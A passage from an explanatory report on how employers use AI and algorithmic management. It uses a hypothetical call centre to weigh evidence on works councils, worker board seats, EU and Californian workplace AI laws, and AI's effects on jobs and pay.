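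Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the system's design and agreed on one that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and also improved the jobs.

The result makes sense if some features of a system hurt workers without doing much for the firm. The call centre gains little by giving every power-cut call a length score of zero, since those calls run long whoever answers them. Managers may not know which features these are until workers tell them. Where the interests of workers and the firm conflict, as over the number of agents, talking would be less likely to produce a design that everyone prefers.

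The main weakness is that the participants judged the outcome themselves. People who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it, and nobody's bonus or job depended on the simulation. The firms also had works council representatives to speak for the workers, which most call centres in Britain or America would not have. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other industries and countries. The experiment is good evidence that such agreements are possible, but the evidence is weak on how often real consultations reach them.

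### Works councils and robots

Findeisen and colleagues studied workplace robots rather than AI. Their sample included 17,721 production workers at 718 German plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018.

Findeisen and colleagues paired each worker at a plant that installed robots with a similar worker at a plant that did not. The two workers had the same kind of job in the same industry, with similar pay and experience, and either both plants had a works council or neither did. Comparing the pairs over time gives an estimate of how robots affected workers. The researchers made this estimate separately for plants with and without works councils, and took the difference as the effect of having a works council when a plant installs robots.

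| Change linked to robots | No works council | Works council |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying at the plant | No clear change | Up about 4 points |
| Chance of having a job anywhere, after three years | Down about 1 point | No change |
| Pay of routine manual workers who stayed | Down about 3.5% | Little change |

Four percentage points is a sizeable effect, because only about 12% of workers left their plants within three years. If it carried over to the call centre, 12 more of its 300 agents would still work there after three years. Workers aged 55 and over gained most in overall employment, because they found it harder to get another job if they lost one. Having a works council did not improve their chances of keeping their jobs any more than it improved those of younger colleagues.

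The effect on retention appeared only in the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy, where employers could easily replace their workers. Other plants tended to keep their workers with or without a works council. Works councils therefore seem to help most where workers are easy to replace, which is also where the business case for trust is weakest.

Works councils are not randomly assigned, and plants that have them tend to be larger, more productive and better paying. Matching removes many of these differences, and the results held up when Findeisen and colleagues controlled for plant size and other investments made at the time. An unmeasured difference, such as more patient owners, could still explain part of the effect, but the study is much better evidence than executives' opinions of their own firms.

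The firms do not seem to have suffered. Plants with works councils were as likely as others to adopt robots, and they bought a higher share of large industrial robots that work behind a fence, which are usually more productive than cheap ones. The share of workers in training was also higher at plants with works councils, by about 5 percentage points before the robots came, 15 while the plants were installing them, and 7 afterwards.

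ZEW's *Technologisation*, a summary by the German economic research institute that published the study, goes further and says that robots raised productivity more in plants with works councils. These plants produced about 12% more value per worker than similar adopters without councils before the robots arrived, and 30% more afterwards. But the 12% estimate is very imprecise. Value per worker could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% lower to 52% higher, so the gap may not have grown at all. Findeisen and colleagues call this part of their work descriptive and say it does not identify causal effects.

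Some of the benefit to existing workers may also have come from hiring fewer new ones, which would have hurt people looking for jobs. Around the time they adopted robots, plants with works councils hired significantly fewer new workers than adopting plants without them, while total employment changed by about the same amount in both groups. One would expect this, since current employees elect the councils. A call centre that promised its 300 agents they would keep their jobs might likewise keep that promise by hiring no one for two years.

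### Seats on the board

Codetermination gives workers a say in how a firm is run, mainly through works councils or seats on the company board. The TUC wants board seats for workers in larger British firms. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the research on both forms. They concluded that codetermination has "zero or small positive effects" on workers and firms, but did not rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability.

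The best test of giving workers board seats comes from a German reform. Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, which appoint and monitor top managers. The reform exempted smaller corporations registered after 10 August 1994, while older ones still had to follow the rule. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) describe how they and a colleague compared corporations founded shortly before that date with those founded shortly after. They also compared them with limited liability companies, whose rules the reform did not change.

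Board seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 4%. There was also no sign that workers demanded so much that owners stopped investing, as some economists had predicted. Firms with workers on the board had, if anything, slightly more capital. The TUC asks for the same one-third share of board seats, so this is fairly direct evidence that its proposal would not raise pay by much or deter investment.

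Studies elsewhere have found broadly similar results. Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991, which led to small wage gains and larger gains in labour productivity. A study of large French firms that had to add workers to their boards from 2015 reached similar conclusions, although French industrial relations are more hostile. Jäger and Schoefer also report that a comparison of countries before and after ten major reforms found no significant effect on wage or productivity growth, but the estimates have wide margins of error and could have missed a moderate effect.

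Jäger and colleagues offer three explanations for why codetermination does so little, and they have different implications for an employer or a government considering it:

- The laws give workers little authority. Shareholders can almost always outvote the workers' representatives on a board, so a stronger right might have larger effects, good or bad.
- Workers in these countries already have a lot of informal influence. A law would then change more in places where managers rarely ask their staff anything.
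- Other institutions, such as industry-wide wage bargaining, already deal with the same problems. This makes it hard to predict what board seats would do in a country without them, like the United States.

The 2026 update puts more weight on how worker representation is designed. In Finland, firms and workers negotiate its form, and usually settle on sharing information and views without giving workers formal power. Jäger and Schoefer think that arrangements close to "pure voice" can produce measurable gains in productivity and more stable employment, even when they do little for workers' power over pay. That is encouraging for an employer that wants only to consult its staff, but less so for anyone who expects consultation to give workers a share of the gains.

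Workers may mainly get what their representatives have direct power over, which would help reconcile the findings on boards and on robots. A works council can contest a dismissal or an individual worker's pay grade, and plants with works councils lost fewer people and avoided pay cuts for routine workers. Worker representatives who hold a minority of board seats do not set wages, and wages did not rise where workers had such seats. This is an interpretation, since nobody has tested the two rights side by side. If it is right, the call centre's agents would gain more from a right to agree the rules for using scores than from a seat on a board that seldom discusses them.

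### What works councils and unions have obtained on AI

Every company in Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey had a works council, so the survey shows how much influence workers have on AI when they have legal backing. In 2025, 53% of works councils said they were involved in introducing new technology and 44% in monitoring its use, but only 35% in planning it. In *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), the law firm Covington advises employers in Germany to check early whether they must involve the works council. At the call centre, the company would decide during planning whether call length should count for 20% of the score or nothing.

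Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two "worlds" of codetermination. In roughly half the companies, managers and works councils cooperate. In the other half, works councils report being left out and having to fight repeatedly for rights the law already guarantees. A legal right to a say evidently doesn't ensure that an employer will respect it, which makes it hard to be optimistic about voluntary promises.

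Many works councils are also poorly prepared to negotiate. Among those at companies using AI, 37% said management had given them enough information to understand it, up from 25% a year earlier. Just over half had done nothing to build their own expertise. Since 2021 they have been able to bring in an outside AI expert at the company's expense, but only 17% had done so. That right gives companies a financial reason to say that a program is not AI, and 28% of works councils reported disputes over the definition. *Negotiating artificial intelligence at the company level*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, adds that AI projects are often global, so German representatives may have to negotiate with managers abroad who don't know the German rules.

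Despite these difficulties, agreements are becoming more common. Four companies had a specific agreement on AI in 2024 and 31 had one in 2025. The two years covered partly different companies, but among the 160 that took part in both, the number rose from 2 to 12. The 31 companies with an agreement in 2025 are still only about 13% of those where Krzywdzinski and Wotschack interviewed the works council, though others have general agreements on computer systems that may cover AI.

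The number of agreements is a poor guide to how demanding they are. At one German telecommunications company, management had to consult the works council before buying new technology, set out its digital technology plans for the next two years, and protect workers' privacy. Under terms like these, the call centre would have heard the evening agents' objection before it bought the scoring program, whereas under a vaguer agreement to use AI responsibly it would not have. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German information and communications technology companies tried to influence AI tools, to find out what conditions workers need to establish a voice. All three companies operate under the same national law, which makes it possible to study factors beyond legal rights, such as expertise and union support.

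Algorithmic management can remove the basis for a works council. Some delivery companies run whole areas through an app that plans shifts, assigns jobs and takes sickness reports, with no manager on site. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* reports that regional labour courts in Cologne, Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein have decided that employees cannot validly elect a works council for such a site, because instructions from an app do not count as institutionalised management. Workers managed this way may therefore have less say over the software than workers with a manager on site.

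Where there are no works councils, unions have to bargain for whatever they get. Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI* examines three unions, in the United States, Italy and Ireland, that have together secured AI-related job protections for about 30,000 workers. These protections go further than the four statements of principle, none of which rules out job cuts. Partnership on AI found that unions could build on existing labour law and earlier agreements about technology, and that negotiations went better when the two sides already trusted each other.

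Partnership on AI also recommends defining AI as a tool and not a replacement for workers, as a starting point for addressing displacement. That wording would need a good deal added to it, because the call centre could sincerely call the drafting program a tool and still find that 200 agents using it could do the work of 300. A promise not to dismiss anyone because of AI is firmer, but the company might later blame the cuts on a fall in calls. Partnership on AI notes that union leaders may need outside help to design adequate long-term protection. Its cases all involve unions that succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often unions ask for such terms and fail.

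Nobody has yet done for AI what Findeisen and colleagues did for robots, though the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes a project that aims to come close. The institute says the role of worker voice "remains largely unstudied". Between November 2025 and September 2028, the project's researchers will combine German administrative records with new surveys of employers to find out whether works councils affect which AI systems firms adopt and how they use them. Because works councils have legal powers, even a clear result would reveal little about employers that ask their staff for an opinion and are free to ignore it.

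## Whether laws change more than voluntary principles

Employers can obey some of the new laws on AI at work without changing much, and many of the rules don't apply yet. There is still reason to expect laws to change more than voluntary principles do, because breaking a law can lead to fines and court orders, while an employer can drop a principle when it becomes inconvenient. For now, the best evidence is a comparison of what employers do in countries with different laws.

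### What managers report in six countries

The OECD survey in which almost two-thirds of firms claimed to consult workers also covered 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms between June and August 2024, all at workplaces with 20 or more people (Stan, 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*).

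In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one of these tools, compared with 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. The OECD's definition was broad enough to include systems that only record working hours, so these totals are a poor guide to how strictly firms manage people with software. Stan's figures for particular uses are more informative.

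| What firms use software for | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of calls, emails or conversations | 55% | 6% |
| Showing staff a performance leaderboard | About 50% | 7% |

The call centre's scoring program monitors tone and helps decide both bonuses and warnings. Such a program would be ordinary in the United States and unusual in Europe.

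Nearly two-thirds of managers whose firms used these tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), decisions whose logic people could not follow (27%), and poor protection of workers' physical and mental health (27%). American managers were the most likely to report problems.

Yet nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits, a complaints channel or consultation. Firms may have added safeguards because they already had problems, so the survey can't show that the safeguards failed, but having them clearly didn't guarantee that a firm avoided problems. TUAC also points out that the firms' consultations mainly involved managers, which falls well short of the principle that workers should have a say.

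### How much of the gap law explains

Stan's article attributes the gap in sanctions to law. The OECD's own brief lists regulation as only one possible reason, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and talks between them.

American firms are more likely to have such software, but this explains only part of the gap. Among firms that use any of the tools, about 74% in the United States sanction workers with software (67% of all firms divided by 90%), compared with 5% in the European countries (4% divided by 79%) and 2.5% in Japan (1% divided by 40%).

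The EU's AI Act and its directive on app-based work can't explain it either, because Ipsos finished its interviews before they applied. Italy and Spain already had national rules on software that manages workers, which may have contributed. Of the four European countries, Italy had the smallest share of firms using software to evaluate workers (27%, compared with 40% in France). But if law is the main cause, it is probably older, more general law. European employers generally need a good reason to dismiss someone, and a low score from a program may not be enough, whereas most American employers can dismiss at will. Data protection law restricts some automated decisions in Europe, and German works councils can block software that monitors staff.

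Japan complicates this explanation, because its firms are not subject to EU law and use software for sanctions even less than European firms do. Dismissal law could account for both low figures, since Japanese law also protects employees against unfair dismissal. A shared reluctance to let software punish people could account for them too. The OECD also describes Japanese business as less digitalised.

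Some of the difference may come from how managers answered. More than three-quarters of American managers said their firms used at least ten of the 15 tools, and some may have counted anything their software could do. That would make 67% too high, but the overcounting would have to be enormous for the true figure to be near 4%.

Law therefore probably explains part of the gap, but a single survey taken at one time cannot show how much. Comparing the same firms before and after a new law would be more convincing. Researchers will soon be able to do this in California, where rules on using software to discipline workers start in July 2027, while employers in most other states will have no such rules.

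### Europe's rules and their delays

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classifies AI used in "employment, workers management and access to self-employment" as high-risk. Employers will have to assign trained people with the authority to act to oversee such systems, and tell workers and their representatives before using them. These duties would apply to both the ranking program and the scoring program.

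The EU has given employers more time to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk rules. In November 2025, after industry raised concerns, the European Commission proposed postponing them, according to Mondaq's *Employers Set to Benefit From Proposed Changes to EU AI Act*. The postponement became law in July 2026, and the duties for employment systems now start on 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

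The Platform Work Directive covers the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. If a platform controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and may not process data on their emotional or psychological state. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can have a person review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

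That is more than the call centre's agents would get from the American best practices, because platforms must comply. But a directive takes full effect only when each country writes it into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three countries the day before the deadline, leaving out Lithuania, and note that countries that miss it risk fines.

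No government voted against the directive in 2024 and only Germany abstained, according to *Zero for 27* (2026), a post on the personal blog Thoughts of European. Governments, like companies, seem to find it easier to agree to a principle than to carry it out.

Platforms may also find ways around the rules. In German food delivery, many riders work for subcontractors. A law that presumes these riders are employees may only make them employees of a small firm that has no control over the app. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour. The upper house of the German parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, but in the autumn it was still asking the government for a draft bill.

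None of this helps the call centre's agents, who are ordinary employees, but the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act might. Algorithmic management is one of five areas under consideration for the Act. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by 5 December.

The content is also uncertain. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, says it is not yet clear whether all five areas will get new measures. The European Trade Union Confederation, in a statement published by industriAll Europe, objects that the Commission is still considering non-binding options.

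Even a strong proposal would take years to affect workplaces. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, almost exactly five years before the deadline for member states to implement it. On the same timetable, a directive proposed this month would not bind employers until the end of 2031.

### California's two laws

California has moved faster. On 30 September 2026 its governor signed SB 947, on discipline and dismissal by software, and AB 1883, on surveillance of workers' emotions and nervous systems.

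SB 947 applies to any "automated decision system" that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement and has a material effect on people. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets these rules from 1 July 2027:

- An employer "shall not rely solely" on such a system for a disciplinary or termination decision.
- An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
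- The employee must get a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a person reviewed the decision, and whom to contact.
- The employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

Employers may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Courts can also grant injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees.

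AB 1883, which is shorter, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous system (text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). The penalty is up to $500 per violation. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, since new Californian laws usually start on 1 January.

Under this ban, the call centre would have to drop its tone score if the score depends on whether agents sound bored or irritated. The evening-shift agent who got a warning for averaging 61 would then be judged only on accuracy and length. If those two weights stayed in proportion, the agent's average would be (50 × 80 + 20 × 30) ÷ 70, or about 65.7, above the warning threshold of 65. The company could respond by raising the threshold, or by scoring polite phrases instead of feelings, which the ban probably permits.

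Both laws are weaker than earlier versions. The April 2026 version of SB 947 would have given workers access to their own data instead of only a description of it, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026). The May version of AB 1883 also restricted facial recognition and inferences from the way people walk, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026). A 2025 bill, SB 7, would have required employers to notify job applicants as well as workers when they used AI in decisions, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Business pressure can weaken bills as well as a company's own principles, although a bill that survives the pressure is harder to ignore than those principles.

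### "Solely" and "primarily"

How much SB 947 requires of the call centre depends on how the centre makes decisions. Suppose 15 agents fall below the threshold in a month, and a warning counts as discipline.

| How the company issues a warning | Reliance on the score | What SB 947 requires |
|---|---|---|
| The program emails everyone below 65 | Sole | The company has to stop |
| A supervisor issues it because of the score | Primary | A person corroborates it, and the agent gets a notice |
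| A supervisor gives more weight to complaints and to calls they have heard | Neither | No corroboration or notice |

A ban only on sole reliance would be easy to satisfy, because a supervisor could approve all 15 warnings from a list. The rule on primary reliance is meant to prevent this, but there are still two ways to comply with it while changing little.

The first is a token check. The person who corroborates a decision may use the "data that was collected or used to produce the [automated decision system] output". A supervisor could open the transcript the program used, see that the figures add up, and confirm the warning, even if the program had garbled the transcript. The law also allows evidence from outside the system, such as interviews or the employee's work, but doesn't require it.

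The penalties do little to encourage more than this. If a supervisor costs $35 an hour, a five-minute check of each of the 15 warnings costs about $44 a month, while the full 30-hour review costs $1,050. Issuing the warnings with no check could cost $7,500 in penalties. That justifies the five-minute checks, but it gives the company no reason to spend another $1,006 on the full review unless the Labor Commissioner or the courts decide that a five-minute check is not corroboration.

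The second way is to say that the score was only one factor. The law doesn't define "primarily", and New York employers have used a similar test to decide that the city's audit law doesn't apply to them. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it either followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. A company that kept no record of what else its supervisors considered would have trouble proving the second.

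But someone has to show that the employer used the system. An employer that claims it relied on the system only secondarily sends no notice, so the agent may never learn that a program scored the calls. Even if the agent gets a notice, it need not state the threshold or what lowered the score. The notice gives a contact for more information, but SB 947 contains no right of appeal.

### Which principles have become duties

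The table compares the six common people-first principles with these laws. It leaves out general employment law, which already bans discrimination in both places.

| Principle | Europe | California |
|---|---|---|
| Worker say | Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives | No duty, though a union contract can replace SB 947 if it protects workers from algorithmic management |
| Transparency | Duties for platforms now, where national law is ready; for other employers' high-risk AI from December 2027 | Notice after discipline or dismissal that relied primarily on a system |
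| Human oversight | Review of significant decisions for platform workers; oversight of high-risk AI from December 2027 | A person must corroborate discipline or dismissal that relied primarily on a system |
| Fairness | High-risk duties under the AI Act from December 2027 | No using a system to infer protected characteristics, such as race or religion, or to break civil rights law |
| Jobs and skills | No duty to keep or retrain anyone | No duty to keep or retrain anyone |
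| Shared gains | No duty | No duty |

Transparency and human oversight have gone furthest towards becoming law. They affect how an employer reaches a decision, so the call centre could follow every rule in the table and still cut its agents from 300 to 200. Keeping jobs and sharing gains would affect the decision itself, but they would cost far more than transparency and oversight, which cost relatively little.

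California's legislature came closest to addressing AI's effect on jobs with SB 951, which would require advance notice of job cuts or reduced hiring due to AI. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in September, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *September 2026 Legislative Update* (2026). Notice would give agents time to look for other work, but the company could still make the cuts.

On jobs and gains, the voluntary statements go further than these laws, but in the weakest language. Phrases like "whenever feasible" and "can consider" would be hard to turn into enforceable duties.

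### Objections to binding rules

Employers' groups object to such laws. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) complains that SB 947 targets low-risk uses of software and brings compliance burdens and legal risk. The bill defines the software it covers broadly, and a small farm may need a lawyer to find out whether its own is included. But a farm that uses a program only to plan shifts has nothing to corroborate, because the corroboration duties apply only to discipline and dismissal. For the call centre, even thorough review would take less than a fifth of one supervisor's time.

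A worker could object that the rules cover too little. As the OECD notes, many algorithmic management tools are not AI, so the AI Act doesn't apply to them. If the company replaced its scoring program with a simple rule that warns anyone whose calls average more than seven minutes, agents might be worse off and have fewer rights. SB 947 avoids much of this problem by also covering statistical modelling and data analytics, though AB 1883 applies only to AI.

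Data protection law covers personal data whether or not AI is involved, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with that law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want the Quality Jobs Act to cover every kind of technology, make employers assess risks before and during use, and require them to suspend harmful systems. They would also hold employers responsible for software bought from vendors. These proposals would deal with the token check better than SB 947 does, since a risk assessment could reveal, before anyone gets a warning, whether the program mishears accents.

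Weak enforcement is a more serious objection. A right to human review does little if no inspector ever checks the reviews, and the OECD says labour and data protection authorities need adequate capacity to stop employers from circumventing the rules. Still, an agent's union or a public prosecutor can use even a badly enforced law against the company, which they usually can't do with a voluntary principle.

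Finally, strict rules might discourage employers from adopting useful software. That would be a loss, because 60% of managers who used the tools told the OECD that their decisions had improved. But there is little sign in the survey that Europe's existing rules had this effect. European firms were not far behind American ones in using at least one tool (79% against 90%). Among the uses Stan lists, American firms led by the largest factor in sanctions (about 17 times) and in monitoring what people say (about 9 times). In every country, firms that used none of the tools most often cited cost as the reason. In the four European countries, resistance from staff came second and concern for workers third.

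Those answers predate the newest laws, which may deter more employers. Some of that deterrence is intended. If the call centre dropped its tone score because of AB 1883, the law would have had its intended effect, and the company could still use the drafting program.

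## Whether workers share the gains: jobs, pay and workload

The new laws in Europe and California leave employers almost entirely free to decide how to share the gains from AI and whether to cut jobs because of it. Many employers promise that AI will help people rather than replace them, but the promise is hard to test because they rarely say which people they mean or what counts as help.

### What would count as keeping the promise

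Suppose the call centre makes this promise, introduces the drafting program and dismisses nobody. About 15% of its agents leave each year, as before, but the company stops hiring replacements. After two and a half years, about 200 of the 300 agents remain, on the same pay and with harder calls to answer. The company can truthfully say that it replaced no one with the program, but it has about 100 fewer jobs, and the people it would otherwise have hired don't know that they missed out.

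A fair test would therefore count jobs the company never advertised as well as dismissals, and measure pay and workload. It would also compare the call centre with a similar one that doesn't use AI, since customers might have left even without AI.

Part of the test is whether agents get some of the gain as higher pay, shorter hours or easier work. If the program saves each agent 20 minutes of a 7.5-hour day, it frees 4.4% of their time. For 300 agents who cost £30,000 a year each, that time is worth about £400,000 a year, before paying for the software. The company could use it to employ 13 fewer agents, pay each agent up to £1,333 more a year, shorten every shift by 20 minutes or have everyone answer more messages.

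### Fewer openings rather than more dismissals

The clearest signs of harm are among workers at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

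The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. The gap also appears in occupations that rely on written knowledge. A new call-centre agent mostly knows things that are written down, such as tariffs and refund rules, while an experienced one also knows how to calm an angry customer.

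Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive, and there are good reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or adjust for exposure to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked.

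Two other recent studies find that the change is mostly in hiring. Kaymak (2026) found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that American unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, while contract terminations also declined. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

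The evidence on graduates as a whole is less gloomy. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American unemployment in June, July and August 2026, which they thought might be the first summer when enough workplaces used AI for the effects to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. This held when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. These results can be compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to get an office job and works in a café still counts as employed.

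The most direct test of whether AI is responsible for the fall in early-career employment comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support. They linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and earnings. Early-career employment in these occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

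That is strong evidence against blaming the early decline on employers that had adopted chatbots. It does not rule out every effect of AI, since a firm might delay hiring because it expects to need fewer people later, or lose work because its customers have started using AI themselves. The records end in December 2024. Since then, AI systems have become able to carry out much longer tasks and the American gap has widened, so the Danish result is a poor guide to what employers are doing in late 2026.

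### Cuts that employers attribute to AI

Employers' announcements suggest that dismissals may be becoming more important. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs and counts announced cuts (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The total for the first 11 months of the year, however, was 692,510, down 41% from the same months of 2025.

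Cuts attributed to AI, by contrast, have risen by 160%, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count. It puts them at 142,393 so far this year, or 21% of the total. In November they were 28% of all cuts. Challenger's Andy Challenger said consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

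These figures are based on what employers say, and employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role. Blaming AI can make job cuts look like modernisation rather than a response to weak sales, while a company worried about its reputation may not mention AI. The announced AI cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, and a Yale Budget Lab analysis that month found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

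Workers' accounts also suggest that direct replacement is still uncommon. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% reported a promotion related to it. The 3% is fewer than 40 people, and workers often can't know why an employer let them go. It also wouldn't include someone who never got an interview because a company had stopped hiring.

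### When higher productivity costs jobs

Early experiments gave employers good reason to expect that AI would help their staff. Humlum and Vestergaard cite studies that found large productivity gains, including Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's (2025) call-centre study, in which the least experienced workers gained most. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found gains of 15% to 30% in field experiments, although mostly on simple tasks and with models that companies have since replaced.

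Whether such gains lead to job losses depends largely on how much more customers buy when the work becomes cheaper. An energy supplier's customers won't call more often just because its agents have become more efficient. With the same number of enquiries, 261 agents can do the work of 300 once they are 15% more productive, and 231 can once they are 30% more productive. The company could keep all 300 only by finding other work for them, perhaps by cutting its prices and winning another supplier's contract. But if the other supplier's call centre then closes, jobs are lost there instead.

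A program can make each new agent much better at the job and still leave the company needing fewer of them, so the experiment that showed AI helping novices is compatible with the later fall in hiring of young people.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% in European firms, with no fall in employment in the short run. The study covered more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Firms may adopt AI because they are already growing, so the study assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms to separate the effect of the technology from the firm's own circumstances.

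The study attributes the gain to capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment and software. The benefits were concentrated in medium and large firms. The method assumes that American adoption affects European firms only through their own use of AI. That assumption might fail if American rivals were also taking their customers. A 4% gain is small enough for a growing firm to absorb without dismissing anyone. The result supports the promise for the period it covers, but it doesn't show that the promise would hold in a call centre where a program could do a third of the work.

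### Whether pay rises

AI can raise or lower the value of a worker's skills. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that wages tend to rise when a technology takes over the parts of a job that need less expertise and increases demand for specialists, and tend to fall when it lets many more people do work that only experts could do before. The drafting program could have both effects. If it answers the simple enquiries, the company needs agents who can handle disputes and may have to pay them more. If it also tells a beginner exactly what to say in a dispute, the company has less reason to pay for experience.

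In Denmark, neither effect was large enough to show up in average pay. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's launch. They ruled out average effects on earnings of more than 2% in either direction, and found no effect even among daily users and people who reported large productivity gains. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by RFBerlin, the institute that published the study, adds that 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

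Most of the saved time went back into the job, with 85% of users saying they spent it on other tasks. Some of those tasks may have been more interesting, but the workers were not paid more for them. The main exception was people who changed occupation. Chatbot users were more likely to do so, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People who change occupation may be more ambitious anyway, and there were too few of them to raise average earnings.

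British data look much more favourable at first. *Artificial intelligence technologies and employee pay in the United Kingdom* (Schulz, Valizade and Stuart, 2025) combined a 2023 survey of workers with a survey of 2,001 employers. Workers who used AI more often tended to be in higher pay bands. For a worker in the middle of the second-lowest band, AI use was associated with about 15% higher pay, enough to reach the bottom of the next band. Among people with few or no qualifications, the link appeared only for those who used AI most or all of the time.

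Such a link can mislead. In the Danish study, chatbot users also earned more than non-users, but they had done so before ChatGPT existed. Schulz and colleagues surveyed workers only once, so they could not check for an earlier pay gap, and they accept that better-paying firms may be more likely to invest in AI. They could also match workers only to groups of similar-sized employers in the same industry and region, not to their own employers. The European study also reports higher wages at firms that adopt AI, so some employers may be sharing their gains, but the British figures are not good evidence that AI caused a 15% rise.

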